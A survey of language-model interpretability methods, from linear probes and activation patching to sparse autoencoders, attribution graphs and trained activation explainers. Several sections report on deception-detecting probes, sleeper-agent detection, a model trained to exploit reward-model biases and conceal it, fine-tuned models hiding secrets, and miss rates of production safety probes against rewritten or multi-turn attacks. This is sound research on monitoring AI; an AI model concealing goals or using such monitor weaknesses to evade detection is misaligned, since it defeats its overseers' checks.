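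Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked where in a model different kinds of linguistic information become available. They trained a series of probes on the 24-layer version of BERT. One probe had access only to the word vectors, the next also to layer 1, the next also to layer 2, and so on. The rise in score as each layer joins, Δ(ℓ), gives an average layer at which probes solve the task:

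average layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 3 adds 1, the average layer, weighted by points added, is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.5. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, the roles of participants in an event and finally coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran its processing steps in a similar order.

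Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after other probes had identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked". Most of the improvement came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to the many examples that could be guessed from shallow statistics. They add that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

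### Probe success as evidence of representation

Researchers differ widely in how much they conclude from probes. One view, which might be called the representational view, is that a simple probe's success is evidence of how the model represents a property. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes how researchers apply this reasoning to syntax. They give a probe as few parameters as possible so that it cannot compute the answer itself, then attribute whatever it finds to the model. A weighted sum cannot parse a sentence, so if one recovers the parse, the network must have done most of the parsing. The transformer's design also supports the argument. Attention heads and feed-forward networks begin by multiplying activations by matrices, so the next layer could also read the information that a linear probe reads.

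Marks and Tegmark make a stronger case by testing the obvious alternative explanations. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which share neither subject nor wording with the training set. To check whether the probes were reading plausibility instead of truth, they trained others on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. Those probes did worse than chance on some sets where plausibility and truth differ, such as negated statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false. These results and the interventions led Marks and Tegmark to conclude that language models of sufficient size "linearly represent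 the truth or falsehood of factual statements".

A model's output may look harmless while its internal reasoning is deceptive, so Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested whether probes could detect deception from the model's activations. They trained the probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tried them on more realistic cases of deception. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

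A false positive rate of 1% is high for a monitor that checks every response. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 10,000 honest ones. A high AUROC can hide this problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when an AI agent falsifies something, but the probe caught only 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

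If a deception probe reads internal reasoning, it should catch cases that a reader of the text would miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with language models that read a transcript of an agent's work and rate how suspicious each step is. It reports that probes catch deception that the agents never put into words. For both methods, the paper sets the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on the same data it uses to measure catch rates, so the catch rates may be lower on new data.

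### Probes as detectors

Other researchers want only a detector that predicts well on new data. They treat a probe as a classifier that takes activations as input and needs little compute, and they don't claim that it shows what the model represents or uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, says that better prediction from activations is "not evidence of privileged or causal state".

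Barez and colleagues defend this use with an experiment on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as the year 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took the difference between mean activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" and prompts where it answers "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. They attribute this to triggered and normal activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them. The result is therefore poor evidence that this direction represents danger, but a safety filter can use the direction even if it doesn't.

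Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings, reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Because the model already computes its activations, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a second language model to read the prompt.

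The standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. On prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, an attack of 100 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to that average, and the probe missed nearly all such attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They chose its threshold on one collection of data and measured its errors on another:

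| Error | Linear probe, averaged | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
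| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A probe with these error rates works best as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination had a lower estimated error than the probe or the language model alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It also begins with a linear probe, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

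### If the score came from a correlate

If the tense probe actually reads the majority tense of the sentence, someone who holds the representational view would have to withdraw the claim that the encoder represents the tense of the main verb. They could still claim that the encoder's activations make the majority tense easy to read, but that claim is about a different property. The probe's simplicity would not justify keeping the original claim, because a weighted sum can read a correlate as easily as the property itself.

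The other findings are open to the same challenge. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether structural probes detect abstract syntax or cues such as how far apart two words are in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark ruled out plausibility as an explanation for their results, but they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using such simple statements. Some truth probes fail on negated statements, which raises the same doubt. Probes for whether a model recognises a safety test may likewise be detecting the format of the questions.

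*AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting deception in transcripts of Gemini's work, but its probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe could not have read Gemini's internal state, so it must have relied on what GLM-4.7-Flash computed from the text. A probe can therefore score highly at detecting deception without access to the model that deceived.

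Someone who wants only a detector can use a probe that responds to a correlate of the property, as long as the two occur together. The test results would still be valid, but the error rates can't be assumed to carry over to inputs where one occurs without the other. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, as one would expect if part of its score came from the topic. The language model reading the prompt did worse on those questions, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Kramár and colleagues also chose to tolerate the problem when they set the threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

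Someone who treats probes only as detectors also could not take a low score as reassurance. If a deception probe responds to a correlate of deception, a low score means that the correlate is absent, and the model may still be deceiving someone. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine further, but they consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results.

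## Finding mechanisms by decomposing and changing activations

A probe can find only the property that its labels describe. If a model solves a problem in a way nobody has thought of, nobody will have written labels for it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

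Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hold that an explanation should name the parts of the network that carry out a computation and show by intervention that those parts matter. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as reverse engineering. A researcher splits the network into parts, hypothesizes what each part does, and tests those hypotheses. Probing instead starts with a concept and looks for something in the network that matches it.

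As in Sharma and colleagues' bracket experiment, interventions can also test whether a model uses information, which a probe score cannot establish.

### Activation patching

The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. Setting the activation to zero is simpler but removes all the information it carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", whose activations carry information about the landmark, the language and the kind of fact the sentence states. Patching in activations from a similar prompt changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

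Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, and record the new scores.

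Let D be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", before the softmax. The recovered effect is

effect = (D(patched) − D(altered)) / (D(clean) − D(altered))

Suppose the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" are 14 and 10 in the clean run, 9 and 15 in the altered run, and 12 and 13 in the patched run. D is 4, −6 and −1, so the effect is 5/10, or 0.5, which means the patch moved the model halfway back to its clean behaviour. Repeating the patched run for every layer, position or attention head shows where the difference between the two landmarks matters.

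*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends taking the difference between two scores because this cancels out the effect of any component that raises both, such as one that promotes city names in general. Zhang and Nanda add that measuring the probability of "Paris" alone can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Copying clean activations into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and copying altered activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If the answer requires both activations A and B, restoring only A does not recover it, because B is still wrong, but altering either one in the clean run breaks it. If either activation is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and altering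 only one in the clean run has no effect.

Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. In one study, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled heads looked less important than they were.

A patching result also applies only to the prompts that produced it. Patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will locate components that distinguish the two leaders, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country, because both answers depend on them.

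Zhang and Nanda found that the result can also depend on how the prompt is altered. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, they compared swapping the landmark for another with adding random noise to the vectors of its tokens. With noise, the effect of restoring the outputs of feed-forward networks peaked clearly around layer 16, as earlier research had reported. The peak barely stood out when they swapped landmarks instead. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high, and in a different task the two methods picked out different attention heads.

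Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swaps instead. They do not dismiss the results obtained with noise, but a claim about where a model stores facts is weakly supported if it depends on one way of altering the prompt.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that an activation affects the output without showing what the activation represents. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks in papers from 2020 and 2021, tests a specific claim about what it represents. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, pairs each of its variables with an activation, and checks whether swapping the variable and swapping the activation have the same result. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention.

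Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular activation, and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that activation with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, S becomes 9 and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

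If b were 2 in both sums, a and a + b would always differ by 2, so the two hypotheses would predict the same output. An interchange intervention is therefore as vulnerable to information overlap as a probe is, unless the inputs make the two hypotheses predict different outputs.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the simple model agree. Full agreement means the simple model correctly predicts the effects of these swaps, even though it leaves out most of the network's detail. This result does not cover untested inputs or variables.

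### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods require choosing which part of the network to swap. A whole layer represents too many concepts at once, and even single neurons represent several. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. Its encoder computes a strength fᵢ, zero or above, for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, weighted by those strengths:

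x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2.4, 1.8). The autoencoder could use the third direction at strength 3, or the first two at strengths 2.4 and 1.8. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalties are 3λ and 4.2λ, so training favours the single direction regardless of what the target model does with the activation.

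The penalty also distorts the strengths. With λ = 1, lowering the strength from 3 to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the autoencoder will understate the feature's strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed a variant to reduce side effects of the penalty (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). Another variant, TopK, limits the number of active features directly.

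Training does not label the directions it produces. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes how researchers label them. Researchers collect the passages on which a feature is strongest and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To grade the label, they give it to a language model with new text and ask the model to predict the feature's strength at each token. The grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

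This procedure was first used on neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more. Features usually score higher than neurons, but their labels can still be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. A plausible label is also weak evidence that the model learned a concept, because researchers can also label features from autoencoders trained on transformers with random parameters.

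Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so researchers cannot check whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a stable dictionary either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data. One score measured how well Gemma still predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activation, with 1 meaning no loss. Cutting the training data by 99% lowered this score from 0.997 to 0.995, but according to the paper, autoencoders that behave alike may not contain the same features.

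### Attribution graphs

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing these steps with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward network's output from that network's input, so the transcoder's features can replace the network's neurons. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one.

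Replacing the feed-forward networks with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues make the transcoder version match the original model exactly on a particular prompt by keeping the attention weights from the original run and adding an error term for everything the transcoder missed. Any transcoder would match after this correction, so the match is not evidence that its features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the correction works for only one input.

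With the attention weights fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect on the target = strength of the source × weight of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour.

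Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or might first have identified the state as Texas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then, together with "capital" features, to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the intermediate step and a shortcut.

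Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals, but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the "Texas" features accompany the computation without affecting it.

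Some of the agreement between a graph and such tests comes from the procedure. The researchers hold activations fixed at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which also makes a positive result more likely.

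Their broader tests gave mixed results. A graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The replacement and original models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in these the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

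The method takes attention weights as given, which leaves a major gap in its explanations. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following the letter B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation determined the attention weights.

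Error terms are another problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study whose interpreted circuits scored only 0.21 for faithfulness and depended on error terms that nobody had interpreted. Newer transcoders have reduced the problem slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates active features across all layers together instead of setting a fixed number for each layer. The share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone rose from 57.7% to 61.7%, and the remaining 38% comes from error terms.

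### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of their features should work well, especially when training data are scarce or the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no data sets, for tasks such as judging grammar and identifying front-page headlines. For each data set, they chose up to 128 features in Gemma-2-9B, taking those whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on the strengths of those features.

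They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They also reduced the training data, unbalanced the classes, flipped some labels and changed the type of text. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they usually picked the best method for each data set using validation data, then scored it on separate test data. Adding the autoencoder to the available methods did not improve results on average. It performed best on 2.2% of the data sets.

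One feature used as such a classifier detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", left out this restriction.

An earlier Anthropic study had found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage over ordinary probes. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they did the same on 60 of their data sets, the autoencoder's share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing the autoencoder with weak probes.

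Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results from Google DeepMind in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new data sets with new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, while about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new data. Retraining the autoencoder on chats closed only about half the gap.

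Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information, since a linear probe did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right concepts or whether the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of concepts. They decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) described the team's wider move from complete reverse engineering towards tasks with measurable results.

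However, the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. While inspecting its features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes, because the probes might otherwise have learned them as shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a data set for detecting AI-written text, where the AI text ended in a full stop more often than the human text. They could also find it without an autoencoder, by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

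Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probing only slightly. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about how useful current autoencoders are than about whether the features are real. Results may also differ by task. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing activations to push the output in a chosen direction.

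### Looking for mechanisms nobody has guessed

Lindsey and colleagues accept that once someone has a hypothesis, a linear probe may be a simpler way to test it. But they argue that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and will get harder as models become more capable.

Lindsey and colleagues' best example is a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model (the system that grades answers during training) and to keep this secret. One feature was active on text about these biases. It was also active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of them when they removed the dialogue format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to think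 of looking for reward-model biases in ordinary conversations.

Lindsey and colleagues say they would not have guessed many of their findings in advance, but they call this judgement subjective because they did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

They also value the method's speed. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. These times exclude training the transcoder, which takes considerable resources. Anthropic (2025) released software that lets other researchers generate graphs for popular open models.

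Much of the interpretation still depends on people. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower features. They therefore group related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

These gaps limit what an audit can establish. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method might catch a concerning process by luck but would very likely miss others, so an audit that finds nothing wrong should only modestly reduce concern that the model is dangerous.

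## Training a model to explain activations end to end

Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders leave much of the interpretation to people. Some researchers instead train a model, called an explainer, to do it. Huang and colleagues argue that this is feasible because a researcher can often check a statement about a model by running the model. If an explainer predicts that a model is about to comply with a harmful request, the researcher can read what the model writes next. The result can be used to train the explainer, which should therefore improve with more data and computing power.

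On this view, an explanation is good if it passes a measurable test. The test might be whether the explainer's statements predict the target model's behaviour, whether they match facts the researcher already knows, or whether the explanation contains enough information to recover the activation it describes. None of these tests requires identifying what each part of the network does. Huang and colleagues value directions in activation space as compressed summaries for people rather than as the network's true structure.

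They also claim that any explainer that does well at such a task must have learned how the target model works internally. This holds only if an explainer could not earn the same reward without that knowledge, and whether it could varies by system.

### Asking an untrained model

The earliest of these methods involved no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the target model on a source prompt and copy one activation. They then run a model on a second prompt and overwrite one of its activations with the copy:

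h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Here h(i, ℓ) is the activation at position i and layer ℓ of the source run, and h̄(i*, ℓ*) is the one it replaces. The function f can leave the activation unchanged or convert it for a different model. This applies activation patching to a new purpose, drawing out a description. Researchers choose a second prompt that asks for one, such as "Tell me facts about X", and put the copied activation at the position of X.

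For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced text about Great Britain from early layers, then about the Great Depression, and about Alexander only from later layers. Without any training data, it did significantly better than probes on six of twelve tasks that tested facts and common sense, and about as well on five.

The output can contain information that the activation did not. If the activation only identifies France and the second prompt is "The capital of X is", the remaining layers can supply "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information. They can rule out only the rest of the source prompt as the origin of that information, because the second run never receives that text.

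Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method with a score for this problem. They put the activation in place of a placeholder in a request to repeat or summarise a message. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from those two words. They therefore score each token of the output:

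relevance = P(token | activation, earlier tokens) − P(token | placeholder, earlier tokens)

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.05 with the placeholder, its relevance is 0.65. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.60 in both cases, its relevance is 0, and a reader should not credit it to the activation.

One test used SelfIE to identify which of two states an object was in, based on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's activations for descriptions from text-based games. Its accuracy was 60–80%, depending on the layer, about the same as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. Random guessing would give 50%, so the lower end of that range is not impressive.

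The wording of the second prompt can determine whether these methods recover any information. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to read a document's topic from the activations of a small Qwen model. When asked directly for the topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt began like a scientific abstract, the continuation carried information about the topic, though 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition. A researcher who tried only the direct question would have reported a negative result caused by the prompt, not the target model.

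### Training on questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to take activations from its middle layers as input, in place of words, and answer questions about them. Ordinary language models are not trained to do this, but other researchers had used a similar method to train them to answer questions about images. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt had difficulty finding activations for which they knew the right answers.

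To create questions with known answers, the researchers wrote instructions for the target model. If an instruction is to talk like a pirate, they know the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation together with the question, and training raises the probability it gives to the known answer. The data set has 16,732 items. In some of them, the activations come only from text after the instruction, so the verbaliser receives no activations from the instruction's tokens and must rely on information that attention has carried forward.

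Barez and colleagues note that this training removes the mismatch that affects Patchscopes, but that a verbaliser trained on narrow data may memorise superficial correspondences. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. The paper leaves LatentQA out of its comparison because including a broken version would have made the paper's own method look better. Other groups have trained working verbalisers on the same data, so the failure suggests a problem with that release more than with the approach.

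One such group, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbaliser that could answer almost any question about an activation. Their prompt to it states the layer, contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and ends with the question. After the verbaliser's second layer, they add the target model's activation v to the activation h at the placeholder:

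h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) would give the same result. This scaling lets the verbaliser accept vectors from many sources without adjustment, but it discards any information in the length of v. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the verbaliser's activations grow excessively during training.

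The verbaliser was trained on three kinds of data. The first was the LatentQA data set. The second was seven classification data sets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The third needs no labels, because the verbaliser receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text and has to write out up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them.

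The full training mixture had about one million examples. The researchers trained verbalisers for Claude Haiku 3.5 and three models with downloadable weights: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Training took little compute by current standards. For Qwen3-8B, it took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

The verbalisers were tested on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one task, 20 versions of Gemma each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it. In another, a Llama model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and concealed this. A third set of models had information about the user's gender but denied having it. The verbalisers had been trained only on activations from the original models, not from the fine-tuned versions.

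| Task | Activation Oracle | Best earlier method using the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hidden word | 21% | 4% |
| Name the hidden constraint | 59% | 52% |

The earlier methods involved up to four steps that researchers had tuned for each task, while the verbaliser needed a single question. However, it identified the hidden word in only 21% of cases. Methods without access to the model's internals did better on one of the three tasks. The best of these made the target model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

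A verbaliser trained only on the LatentQA data came within the margin of error of the best earlier internal methods on all three tasks, but its results were less stable. On the gender task it scored 91% with the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and 65% with the next best. Adding data helped in most cases. To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, Karvonen and colleagues trained two verbalisers for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each, one of them without the task of predicting neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser with more varied data did better on most measures, and one trained on the full million examples did better still.

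They also tested the verbaliser on activation differences, which were not in its training data. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. They gave the verbaliser the difference and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent with these descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. An existing method scored the same, but its users had to tune it on about 100 trial outputs.

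Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser shows none of its reasoning, so a researcher can't trace an answer back to a mechanism. They also note that it wasn't trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it is only guessing.

### Predicting text through a short list of concepts

Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoders keep part of the path from activation to answer open to inspection. The encoder scores every concept in a dictionary, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. A second matrix turns what remains back into a vector:

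a′ = W_emb(TopK(W_enc a + b))

Here a is the target model's activation, each row of W_enc is the direction of one concept, and b adjusts the scores. If k = 2 and four concepts score 5, 1, 3 and 0.5, the encoder keeps only the 5 and the 3. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and kept 16 per token.

Pretraining uses web pages, which the researchers cut into passages of 48 tokens. The target model reads the first 32. The encoder compresses its activations at the 17th to 32nd tokens, and the verbaliser has to predict the last 16 from those concepts. With s₁ to s₁₆ for these tokens, the loss is

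L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′)

The loss is small when the verbaliser gives high probability to each token that follows. The verbaliser can do this well only if the encoder passes on useful information, so training improves both parts together.

Because these tokens come from the web page rather than the target model, pretraining rewards concepts that help predict what people write, whether or not the target model would have used them. Huang and colleagues also tried training the verbaliser to match the target model's predictions, but the results were similar or slightly worse.

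After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the verbaliser to answer questions, using conversations in which the target model appeared to assume something about the user, such as marital status. They kept only conversations where the model's answers to several questions fit that assumption, which ties the labels to behaviour more closely than an instruction does. They held gender and age out of this training. On those attributes, the system matched a LatentQA verbaliser after 36 million tokens of pretraining, even though the LatentQA verbaliser reads the entire activation. The system performed poorly when they replaced the encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

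The encoder never receives the question. If it did, it could work out the answer and use one concept as a signal for "yes", and a human reader would learn little about the activation from the list of concepts. Without the question, it has to choose concepts that would help with many questions. The verbaliser never receives the original activation, so it can get information about the target model only through those concepts.

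Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the verbaliser mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so the explanation agrees with the result of an intervention.

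The evidence is weaker in another case. The target model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the verbaliser's explanations named legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts and responsibility was highly active in 48 of the 50 cases. This is evidence that the activations contain legal information, but any request to rob a bank would probably activate such a concept, whatever the reason for the refusal. Huang and colleagues accept that it is hard to test experimentally why the model refused.

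The results on jailbreaks were uneven. Huang and colleagues gave the verbaliser activations from the prompt only and counted how often it mentioned the harmful action. It did so 50% of the time for a jailbreak that presents the instructions as part of a dream, while the rates for LatentQA and for direct questions to the target model were below 30%. For a more complicated jailbreak, removing the encoder and giving the verbaliser the whole activation more than tripled the rate, so the encoder's short list had left out relevant information.

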